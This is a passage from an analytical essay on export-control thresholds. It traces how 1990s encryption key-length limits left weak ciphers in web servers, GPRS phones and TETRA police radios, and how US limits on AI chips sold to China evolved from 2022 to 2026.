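However, a limit can last for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Brockmann and colleagues note that people often criticize the missile regime for updating its list slowly, and any one of its 35 members can block a change. This probably explains only part of the stability, because the Wassenaar Arrangement also requires consensus, and its members still raised their computer limits repeatedly when ordinary products passed them.

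The thermal cameras are stronger evidence against relying on physics. Nine frames per second is still poor for aiming, but the controls lost much of their value once Chinese companies could sell fast cameras to anyone. Physical limits are also weaker when a military buyer can do the same job another way. A country that wants to hit a target 300 kilometers away no longer needs a fast missile with a heavy warhead if many slow drones with small warheads will do.

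Whether a limit lasts seems to depend more on what civilian customers want than on whether the number describes a physical task. Satellite receivers are among the most widely sold electronic devices in the world, but their speed limit has lasted because hardly anyone on the ground or in an airliner needs to exceed it. The limit causes trouble for small satellites, which do need to exceed it. Factories had good reasons to buy five-axis machines, and because of that demand the old limit on axes did not last, even though the shape of a propeller had not changed.

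On this reasoning, the quantum limits should become outdated more like the computer limits did, since every civilian user wants more qubits and fewer errors. China's drone controls already face the same pressure from civilian use. On October 19, 2026, its commerce ministry revised the specifications, which include a three-hour endurance figure (Chen, 2026, *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*). The ministry tightened controls on some higher-risk equipment but made it easier to export products that had become common in civilian use.

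## Weak encryption that outlived the key-length limits

The US government stopped limiting the strength of most exported encryption in January 2000, but companies had spent eight years building products to meet the limits. Web servers, phones and police radios kept the weak ciphers after the rules changed, and researchers were still finding them in the 2020s.

On the web, the weak ciphers survived because of a compatibility feature. In the 1990s an American bank's website had to work for foreign customers whose browsers supported only export-grade encryption, which limited public keys to 512 bits. In the protocol that secures web connections, first called SSL and later TLS, the browser first sends a list of the ciphers it supports and the server picks one. A server could therefore use strong encryption with American browsers and export-grade encryption with foreign ones. By 2015 many servers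 still supported the export-grade ciphers for old software. This seemed harmless because modern browsers no longer requested them.

### FREAK, Logjam and DROWN

Researchers published two attacks in 2015 that exploited this leftover weak encryption. In both, an attacker who controls part of the network between a browser and a server, such as a Wi-Fi hotspot, alters the opening messages. The server then receives a request for export-grade encryption that the browser never made.

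The first attack, FREAK, became public on March 3. The server answers the altered request with a temporary 512-bit RSA key. A browser that had asked for normal encryption should reject this key, but several widely used programs accepted it because of a bug. The attacker could then factor the key and read or change the traffic. According to *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015), Nadia Heninger had shown that factoring a 512-bit key took about seven hours and $100 of rented Amazon computing. The same job had taken more than seven months in 1999.

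The iVote paper concerns an online election in the Australian state of New South Wales that began less than two weeks after the disclosure. The voting site loaded a visitor-tracking script from an outside company's server, which still supported export-grade RSA. An attacker could therefore have tampered with code running in voters' browsers, although the election had nothing to do with American exports.

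Logjam, the second attack, worked even on browsers without the bug. It targeted Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which the two sides use a large prime number to agree on a secret. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) explains that the export version limited the prime to 512 bits but otherwise used the same messages as the normal version. The server signed the prime but not the name of the option it had chosen, so the browser treated the short prime as an ordinary one. *What's in a Downgrade?* (2018) attributes FREAK to faulty browser software and Logjam to the design of the protocol.

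Breaking a 512-bit Diffie-Hellman exchange is harder than factoring one RSA key of that length, but most of the work depends only on the prime. An attacker can do that part once and reuse the results against every server with the same prime. Adrian and colleagues spent about a week and 89,000 processor-core hours on each of two primes. After that, they could break a connection in 70 seconds on average. By 2017, better software and hardware had cut the time per prime from about a week to about two days.

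Those two primes were enough to attack most of the exposed sites. In March 2015 the team scanned 539,000 secure sites among the million most popular domains and found that 8.4 percent, or about 45,000, still supported export-grade Diffie-Hellman. Of those sites, 92 percent used one of the two primes, and the more common one came built into many versions of Apache, a popular web server program. Programmers had thought sharing a prime was harmless, which is probably true if the prime is long enough.

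DROWN, an attack announced in March 2016, could decrypt a victim's modern connection without altering it. The attacker recorded the connection, then sent a series of queries to any server that held the same RSA key and still accepted SSL 2.0, a 1995 protocol with 40-bit export ciphers. By breaking the 40-bit encryption on the answers, the attacker could gradually work out the secret of the recorded connection. A forgotten mail server could therefore expose a well-run website that shared its key. The researchers estimated that a third of HTTPS servers were vulnerable and that an attack cost about $440 in rented computing.

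Browser makers responded to Logjam by rejecting short primes. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, has no export-grade options, and the server's signature covers the whole negotiation, so an attacker cannot change the choice of cipher unnoticed. Old configurations are still common enough that *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of how websites are adopting post-quantum encryption, checks servers for export-grade RSA and Diffie-Hellman. The study treats support for them as only a warning sign, because an attacker also needs a browser that accepts the weak key.

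### GEA-1, a 64-bit cipher with 40 bits of strength

The weak web options appeared in published specifications, but the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which sets standards for phones and radios, kept several ciphers from the 1990s secret. Outsiders therefore could not easily check how strong those ciphers were.

GEA-1, a cipher with a 64-bit key, encrypted data between a phone and the network in GPRS, the mobile internet service of second-generation (2G) networks. In *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021), Stennes, Rotella and colleagues showed that an attacker can break it with about 2⁴⁰ operations, 44.5 gigabytes of memory and a short stretch of data whose content is already known. Trying every key would take nearly 17 million (2²⁴) times as many operations.

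GEA-1 is weak because of how it loads its key into three registers, the banks of bits that generate its output. Two of the registers hold 64 bits between them and should be able to start in any of 2⁶⁴ combinations, but the loading procedure can produce only 2⁴⁰. To see whether this could be an accident, Leurent and his colleagues tried a million random designs of the same type. The worst still allowed 2⁵⁵ combinations, 32,768 times as many as GEA-1 (Leurent, 2022, *Cryptanalysis of GEA-1 and GEA-2*). The researchers concluded that the designers had probably weakened the cipher on purpose.

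The 40-bit figure is part of the evidence that export rules were the reason for GEA-1's weakness. It matched the American limit for mass-market software, and Leurent notes that France also allowed exports of 40-bit cryptography in the 1990s. French law did not require authorization to use or import ciphers that could be broken in 2⁴⁰ trials, although sellers and exporters still had to complete formalities. GEA-1's design brief also called for a cipher that companies could generally export under the restrictions of the time. In 2021, ETSI confirmed to the news site Motherboard that export regulations had limited the cipher's strength.

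Phone makers were supposed to stop including GEA-1 in 2013, but many did not. *gea implementation* (2021), a software project that reproduces the ciphers, reports that most handsets still supported GEA-1 and its successor, GEA-2. The researchers had found that GEA-2 also fell short of 64-bit strength, but they found no signs that it had been deliberately weakened. ETSI then decided that phones should drop GEA-2 as well, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists*.

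The replacement, GEA3, dates from the 2000s, and most operators had probably adopted it by 2021. Later generations of mobile networks use other ciphers. It is unclear how many phones in use in 2026 still accept GEA-1, but there are fewer opportunities to exploit it as operators close their 2G networks.

### TEA1, an 80-bit cipher with 32 bits of strength

Police forces and utilities keep radio equipment for decades, so replacing a cipher in their networks is much harder. Many of these networks use TETRA, a radio standard that ETSI developed in the 1990s. TETRA had four secret ciphers, all with 80-bit keys. European emergency services could buy TEA2, and approved emergency services elsewhere could buy TEA3. TEA1 was for general use worldwide. TEA4 was also for general use but was rarely adopted.

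Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, extracted the first three ciphers from a Motorola radio and its software. They found that TEA1 compresses its 80-bit key to 32 bits before encrypting, which reduces the number of possible keys by a factor of 281 trillion. An ordinary gaming graphics card could try every remaining key in 52 seconds. TEA2 and TEA3 have much the same structure but use the full 80 bits, so the designers plainly knew how to build a stronger version. The researchers called the weakening obviously deliberate.

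Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, confirmed to the journalist Kim Zetter that TEA1 "wouldn't be exportable" with 80 bits of real strength. In Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, he explains that a separate group of ETSI cryptographers, some of them government employees, designed the cipher in consultation with governments. Those working on the TETRA project learned of the shortened key only when the group delivered the software. Murgatroyd would not call the shortened key a backdoor. An official reply quoted in Schneier's *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios* also denied that there was one, but acknowledged that national security agencies had helped specify the standard.

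Export rules explain why TEA1 was weak, but not why customers were told only about an 80-bit key. Buyers of Netscape's 40-bit browser could at least find out how weak its encryption was. An ETSI spokeswoman told Zetter that manufacturers knew TEA1's key had been reduced and could have told buyers. At least one government seems to have known too. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) points to a leaked 2006 American diplomatic cable about Italian TETRA radios for Iran. The cable described their encryption as "less than 40-bits," which fits TEA1's real strength rather than its advertised one.

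The 40-bit limits also do not explain why the designers went down to 32 bits. Murgatroyd thought 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier, but the key searches of the 1990s suggest otherwise. In 1995 Doligez found a 40-bit key in eight days. A 32-bit key has 1/256 as many possible values, so the same machines would have needed about 45 minutes for a cipher of similar complexity. TEA1 was therefore safe from amateurs only while its design was secret.

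The weak cipher also spread well beyond the countries that Western governments distrusted. *Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked* reports that TEA1 was the only TETRA cipher available to police and armed forces in countries such as Iran. American pipelines, railways and electric grids also used it, and utilities were generally not eligible for the stronger versions. When Zetter pressed Murgatroyd on the danger that an attacker could send false commands to such systems, he replied that this was much harder than listening in because it required a false base station. The researchers disagreed, and their paper describes how an attacker with the key could encrypt forged messages.

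Three new ETSI ciphers, TEA5, TEA6 and TEA7, became available around March 2023. ETSI planned to keep them secret too, as governments had strongly recommended. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* reports that ETSI decided to publish its encryption algorithms only after the Dutch team had reverse-engineered the old ones.

New ciphers do little for an existing network until its owner updates or replaces every radio, and Meijer and colleagues see no secure way to run the old and new ciphers side by side during the change. The 2024 *Cryptanalysis* paper describes TEA1 as widely used in pipelines, railways and power grids, and many of those networks probably still run it in 2026.

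The researchers had suggested adding end-to-end encryption, a second layer that protects a message from sender to recipient. They later examined one such product and found that it shortened a 128-bit key to 56 bits, as Schneier reports in *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios*. Export controls may explain the choice, since 56 bits is the longest key that today's export lists leave uncontrolled.

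### The 56-bit line in today's rules

The main encryption figures in the US control list still date from the 1990s. *Key Length*, a Bureau of Industry and Security guidance page for exporters, gives three thresholds.

| Type of encryption | Controlled above | Common strength in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, with one shared secret key | 56 bits | 128 or 256 bits |
| Public-key, such as RSA and ordinary Diffie-Hellman | 512 bits | 2,048 bits or more |
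| Public-key, using elliptic curves | 112 bits | About 256 bits |

The elliptic-curve figure is consistent with the first one. The best general attack on an n-bit curve takes about 2^(n/2) steps, so breaking a 112-bit curve takes about 2⁵⁶ steps, which is the number of possible 56-bit keys.

Nearly every phone, browser and messaging app exceeds these thresholds, so in practice the thresholds now determine only which products count as encryption, rather than separating strong encryption from weak. An exporter's obligations then depend on the exemptions. Most products sold to the general public qualify for a mass-market entry and can go to most countries without a license. License Exception ENC covers most of the rest, though companies must submit some sensitive products for review first, and some sales to foreign governments still need a license. Exports to embargoed countries remain restricted.

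Officials have gradually reduced the paperwork. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) dropped some of the reporting requirements. Since 2000, programmers had been required to send a notice when they published encryption source code online. They now have to do so only if the code uses non-standard cryptography.

The old thresholds did not cover post-quantum algorithms, public-key methods that should resist attack by a large quantum computer. Wassenaar members agreed to add these in December 2018, and the United States did so in May 2019. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2019) removed the phrase "in excess of 56 bits of symmetric key length, or equivalent" from the main entry because experts had not settled how to compare the new algorithms with the old. The entry now refers to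 a "described security algorithm," which a technical note defines. The 2019 rule added the post-quantum algorithms to that note, which already contained the 56-bit and 512-bit figures. The bureau's guidance page still quotes the earlier wording.

The post-quantum part of the definition identifies algorithms by the mathematical problem that protects them, such as finding short vectors in a lattice, instead of by key length. It also gives examples. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Imposes Controls on Five Types of 'Emerging Technologies'* lists several of these, including Kyber, which became the basis of a US government standard in 2024, and SIKE, which researchers broke in 2022 in about an hour on a single processor core. A list of named algorithms can therefore go out of date too, though in SIKE's case the result is a control on something too weak to matter.

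The bureau wanted to treat post-quantum products the same way as existing encryption, and did not argue that they were especially dangerous. It left License Exception ENC unchanged, so a phone maker that adds Kyber to its messaging app faces much the same rules as before.

The exemptions have created loopholes in other controls. Many powerful chips include encryption, so an exporter could classify one as a mass-market encryption product. The mass-market entry now has separate paragraphs for products that also reach the performance limits for AI chips, according to *Classification Details*, an online copy of the list.

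## Limits on single AI chips, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the United States began requiring a license to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would refuse applications by default. Adjusted peak performance, the measure used for complete computers, misses most of what these chips do, so officials added a new entry to the Commerce Control List, 3A090, that measures performance differently. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justifies the controls on the grounds that China was using advanced computing to design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens.

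### The two tests of October 2022

A chip needed a license only if it met both of these conditions:

- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operations, was 4,800 or more
- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting all connections in both directions except those to memory

Multiplying by bit length puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. BIS gave two examples of a chip exactly at the limit, one performing 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the other 300 trillion 16-bit operations. If a chip could work at several bit lengths, the highest result counted. Exporters had to use the highest speed the manufacturer claimed, but BIS excluded the gain from skipping some of the zeros in a calculation, which doubles the advertised speed of many AI chips.

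Both limits closely match the specifications of Nvidia's A100. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links to other Nvidia chips carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Six weeks before the rule, the government had told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell the A100 and its successor, the H100, to China. The rule extended that requirement to any chip that reached both limits.

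The second test made some sense because developers train a large model on hundreds or thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a chip with slow links is less useful for training. The test also spared gaming hardware. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that went on sale the same month, scores about 5,285, but its connection to the rest of the computer carries only 64 gigabytes per second.

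But the rule covered only chips that met both tests, so Nvidia could avoid it by lowering a chip's link speed without reducing its computing performance. By November 2022 it was selling the A800, a modified A100, and the H800, a modified H100, followed in March 2023.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Speed × bit length | Links to other Nvidia chips (gigabytes per second) | License for China under the 2022 rule |
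|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | No |

The connection to the rest of the computer adds 64 gigabytes per second to the A800's total and 128 to the H800's, bringing them to 464 and 528, still under the limit. The H800 was therefore legal to sell, although it was more than three times as fast as the chip the limit was modeled on. Nvidia did reduce the H800's speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which made it a poor chip for simulating nuclear explosions, the use that had worried officials in the 1990s, but made almost no difference to AI.

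BIS later defended imposing the 2022 rule quickly, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers. Those buyers still had about seven months to buy H800s and nearly a year to buy A800s.

### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023 BIS dropped the transfer test. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) received 43 public comments on the original rule, several of them complaining that it was too complex, and it promised simpler calculations. The product of speed and bit length now got a name, total processing performance (TPP):

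TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × bit length

The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. An exporter can therefore usually calculate TPP by multiplying the advertised speed by the bit length, as before, which again gives 4,992 for the A100. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now required a license, however slow its links.

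Below 4,800, the rule also depended on performance density:

performance density = TPP / applicable die area in square millimeters

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area includes only the area of logic dies made with the three-dimensional transistors that manufacturers adopted at about the 16-nanometer generation. The A100's die measures 826 square millimeters, so its density is 4,992 / 826, or about 6.0. The limits below applied to data-center chips going to China.

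| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Get a license, with a presumption of refusal |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Get a license, with a presumption of refusal |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notify BIS, which could demand a license |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notify BIS, which could demand a license |

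Officials added density as a measure because buyers can combine chips that are each below the limit, as they had done with computers. One official told reporters that the measure was meant to prevent "chiplet workarounds," according to Export Compliance Daily. Chiplets are small dies that a maker or customer joins to do the work of a large one.

The density limit makes legal chips use silicon inefficiently, though it does not stop anyone from combining them. A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,799 is exempt only if its density is below 1.6, so it needs at least 4,799 / 1.6, or about 3,000 square millimeters of silicon. Chip-printing machines can make a die of at most about 860 square millimeters. The maker would therefore need four very large dies to get less than a third of the processing power of one H100.

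BIS also extended the license requirement to more than 40 other countries and to buyers elsewhere whose parent companies were based in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

Gaming cards were exempt from the density limits but not from the main processing limit. The RTX 4090, a consumer product, exceeded that limit in the month BIS first set it, but the transfer test kept the card outside the controls for a year. Nvidia then slowed the card to a TPP of about 4,700 for China and called it the RTX 4090 D. In the next generation, which arrived in January 2025, the ordinary card had a TPP of about 6,700 and the Chinese version about 4,750.

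### The H20 and its memory

Within weeks of the 2023 rule, the research firm SemiAnalysis published the specifications of three new Nvidia chips for China. The H20 and L20 fell into the same gap in the table above, and the L2 fell into another.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (square millimeters) | Performance density | Why it needed no license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | TPP under 2,400 and density under 3.2 |
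| L20 | 119.5 × 16 = 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | TPP under 2,400 and density under 3.2 |
| L2 | 96.5 × 16 = 1,544 | 294 | 5.2 | TPP under 1,600 |

The most important chip was the H20, which used the same die as the H100 with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled. Its TPP was 1.3 percent below the limit and only 15 percent of the H100's. This reduced its performance in training large models far more than Nvidia's changes had reduced the H800's.

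But the rule no longer covered link speed, so the H20 had the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice the H800's speed. The rule had never covered memory, and the H20 had 96 gigabytes that could deliver 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3,350 gigabytes per second for the H100.

Fast memory matters most when a finished model is answering questions, which engineers call inference. A language model writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time. For each token the chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory, and then perform about two operations per weight. So, roughly,

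reading time = size of the model / memory bandwidth

arithmetic time = 2 × number of weights / operations per second

Take a model of 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each, which occupies 70 gigabytes, and a single user.

| Chip | Reading time per token | Arithmetic time per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 17.5 milliseconds | 0.47 milliseconds | 57 |
| H100 | 20.9 milliseconds | 0.07 milliseconds | 48 |

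The chip can read from memory and calculate at the same time, so the slower task determines the total time. Here, reading takes much longer than calculating, and the H20 comes out about 19 percent faster than a chip with nearly seven times its TPP.

The H20's advantage shrinks in a busy data center. A server can read the weights once for many users, but the arithmetic grows with each user. On the same assumptions, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 295, so an operator with heavy traffic would still prefer the H100. Including the memory each conversation needs, which this calculation leaves out, would help the H20 somewhat. Long questions also favor the H100 because reading them takes a lot of arithmetic. Still, TPP badly understated what the H20 could do because it ignores memory bandwidth. That omission mattered more from late 2024,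 when developers began releasing models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

### Memory, transistors and a private letter

In December 2024, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor. The rule covered only stacks sold separately, so it did not yet apply to the memory in the H20. It set a limit of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter on memory bandwidth density, which is a stack's bandwidth divided by its area. An older type of stack that delivers 460 gigabytes per second from about 110 square millimeters has a density of 4.2, more than twice the limit. BIS said that every high-bandwidth memory stack then in production exceeded the limit.

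The rule targeted Chinese chip designers such as Huawei, which relied on foreign memory. It did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, so a Chinese company that could no longer buy the stacks freely could still buy an H20 containing the same kind of memory.

In January 2025 BIS added a limit for chip factories. Companies such as TSMC of Taiwan make chips designed by other firms and may not know a chip's TPP or its real owner. In 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made die in a Huawei AI processor, although the United States had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. According to press reports, another Chinese company had ordered the dies.

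The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reversed the burden of proof. When a factory makes an advanced logic chip for a designer that the bureau has not cleared, the rule presumes that the chip is a controlled data-center chip. The law firm ArentFox Schiff explains that this presumption seriously affects ordinary products because the worldwide license requirement can otherwise exempt chips not designed or marketed for data centers.

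One way to overcome the presumption is for a trusted factory or packaging company to attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The A100 has about 54 billion transistors and the H100 about 80 billion.

Transistor count is a cruder guide to AI performance than TPP, since phone processors also have billions of transistors. But a factory can estimate the count from the die area and its own manufacturing process, without relying on the customer's description. The scheduled increases are also unusual, because officials had always raised the computer limits after ordinary products reached them.

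In November 2026, a new rule made the count less useful to some designers. It narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where a designer or its parent company is based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), mainly addresses Chinese companies' use of chips in data centers abroad.

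In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. BIS did not publish the limits, but the Financial Times, citing a notice Intel had sent its Chinese customers, reported them as 1,400 gigabytes per second for memory, 1,100 for links and 1,700 for the two combined. The H20's memory bandwidth was nearly three times the reported memory limit. A few months later Nvidia changed its Chinese gaming card again, cutting its memory bandwidth from 1,792 gigabytes per second to 1,344, just below that limit.

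Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of H20 stock and orders. In July 2025 the administration promised to grant the licenses, and in August it began to do so, after Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from the licensed sales. The license requirement stayed in place. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when the letter arrived.

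### What the 21,000 limit changed

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from January 15, put this into the regulations with two more limits. BIS would consider applications to export a chip to China or Macau case by case if its TPP was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

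BIS amended its instructions for reviewing license applications but left entry 3A090 unchanged, so a TPP of 4,800 still triggers the license requirement. The 21,000 figure affects only how BIS reviews an application.

| Data-center chip for China | License needed | How BIS judges an application |
|---|---|---|
| TPP under 4,800 and below the density limits | No, unless BIS has told the maker otherwise, as with the H20 | |
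| TPP from 4,800 to under 21,000, with memory under 6,500 gigabytes per second | Yes | Case by case, if the exporter meets the conditions |
| TPP of 21,000 or more, or memory of 6,500 gigabytes per second or more | Yes | Presumption of refusal |

BIS named two chips as examples. The H200 has a TPP of 15,824 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, which the TPP limit does not cover. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Officials set the new TPP limit half a percent above the MI325X to let it into China, whereas in 2022 they had set the limit just below another product to keep it out.

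This was a large change in the chips China could hope to buy. Nvidia's B300, which it began selling in 2025, performs about 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 56,000. That is 23.6 times the H20's TPP but only 3.5 times the H200's. Del Sozzo and colleagues make the same comparison in their study of Nvidia's chips.

The conditions did much of the work that a performance ceiling cannot do. An exporter had to certify that:

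- total shipments of the product to China and Macau would be no more than half of what American customers had received
- the sales would not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them
- the Chinese customer would screen the people using the chips remotely
- an independent American laboratory would test a sample from each shipment before it left the country

The new policy covers only chips exported from the United States. Applications to send them to China from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to pass through the United States on their way to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the US government collects a 25 percent tariff when the chips enter the United States.

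### Licensed, shipped and stuck in Hong Kong

License figures are normally confidential, but on November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published some of them. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS granted these approvals from December 2025 through May 2026, for chips from Nvidia and AMD. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military.

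BIS approved about a quarter of the chips requested. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Far fewer chips arrived than BIS approved. Kessler told Congress on July 14 that there had been "very few shipments," according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief that opposed the sales. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described deliveries that week as negligible even though more buyers had licenses. By then the shortfall was mostly due to China's government, which wanted its companies to use domestic chips and required its own import licenses. In August it let the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent, according to James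 (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, but most of the chips each company had American permission to buy had to stay outside the mainland.

Sales then picked up briefly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

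AsiaOne also carried earlier Reuters findings that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s and that around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's approval. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips had already cleared the American controls.

These figures are not fully consistent. At about $27,000 per H200, a price reported at the end of 2025, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 89,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost about $16 billion. Nvidia may not have counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or the estimate may be too high. Either way, probably tens of thousands were in use on the mainland by November, about a tenth of the number BIS had approved by May.

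### How DeepSeek trained on the H800

The best-documented use of chips designed to fit an export limit is by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In December 2024 it released V3, a model that performed about as well as leading American models of the time, along with a technical report on how it had trained the model. The company used 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. According to the report, this sum excludes earlier research and experiments. It also does not reflect the cost of buying the chips.

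V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It divides most of its weights into groups called experts and sends each token to the few experts that suit it. The experts are spread over many machines, so the chips spend a lot of time passing tokens around. DeepSeek's engineers found that, without special measures, communication would have taken about as long as computation.

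DeepSeek's engineers reduced the traffic between machines by sending each token to experts on at most four of them. They also scheduled training so that the chips exchanged data for one batch of text while calculating on another. On each H800, they reserved 20 of the 132 processing units, about 15 percent, for moving data. In a 2025 follow-up paper, the company said it had avoided splitting each layer of the model across several chips during training, a common method, because the H800's links were too slow.

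It is harder to say how much of this effort was due to the export rule. The H800's links between chips inside one machine carry 400 gigabytes per second in total, or 200 in each direction, of which the engineers could use about 160. The H100's links carry 450 in each direction. But the connections between machines carried only 50 gigabytes per second per chip, and the rule had not slowed them, so a team with H100s would have faced much of the same bottleneck and could have used some of the same solutions. The H800's slower links took up some of DeepSeek's computing power and a good deal of skilled engineering, which is a modest effect for a rule meant to keep such chips out of China altogether.

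DeepSeek's use of H800s tests only the 2022 version of the chip limits, though it is often cited as evidence against chip limits in general. The H800 has the full processing power of an H100, and from October 2023 it needed a license. DeepSeek showed that a limit on link speed is a weak substitute for a limit on processing. It didn't show that a company could do the same with H20s, and the same arithmetic would take nearly seven times as many of those chips.

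### Whether the limits failed

People who think the limits failed can point to the first three years, when Nvidia designed a legal product within weeks or months of each rule, officials needed a year or more to respond, and Chinese companies stayed close behind American ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025. American models were still ahead in late 2026, but a lag of months is small for a policy meant to hold back a competitor.

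The other reading is that the limits made AI more expensive for Chinese companies and kept them from working at the largest scale. DeepSeek's statements support this. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. When the company published its V3.2 model in December 2025, it wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less computation. This admission carries some weight because DeepSeek had been praised over the previous year for not needing more equipment, though a developer that has fallen behind may prefer to blame its equipment.

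The gap in chips is much wider than the gap in models. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip in 2025, performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 12,500. That is a fifth less than the H100's, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, and less than a quarter of the B300's. Huawei announced plans in September 2025 for chips with a TPP of only 8,000 in 2026 and about 16,000, the level of the H100 and H200, at the end of 2027.

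Huawei makes up for its weaker chips by linking more of them. SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that a 384-chip Huawei system delivered about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's leading system, which had 72 chips, but used almost four times as much electricity. Production volume was another weakness. Kessler estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, less than a quarter of the number that BIS later approved for sale to China in six months.

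It is hard to credit 3A090 with all of this, because Huawei's trouble making chips comes more from separate controls on chip-making equipment and its loss of access to TSMC. The narrow gap between Chinese and American models doesn't establish the rule's effect either, because Chinese developers also had chips bought before each rule, smuggled chips, rented computers abroad and American research. Without any limits, the gap might have been even smaller.

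Chinese companies' behavior in 2026 is better evidence. American exporters applied to send China 3.4 million chips, though the design was two or three years old and the chips carried an extra 25 percent tariff. Some of those requests were probably inflated, since applicants expected BIS to cut them. Even so, exporters would not have filed them if their Chinese customers could get all the computing power they wanted at home. James reports that domestic chips dominated the Chinese market by August, but Beijing had to restrict imports to keep it that way.

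An American limit of 4,800 can still restrict how much computing power China has as long as Chinese factories cannot make enough chips, even though Huawei was making one rated at about 12,500 by 2025. By the method of the 1995 Stanford study, the limit should already be obsolete, but the study considered a laboratory that needed one good computer, while an AI developer needs tens of thousands of chips.

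## Limits on total computing power and rented access, 2022 to 2026

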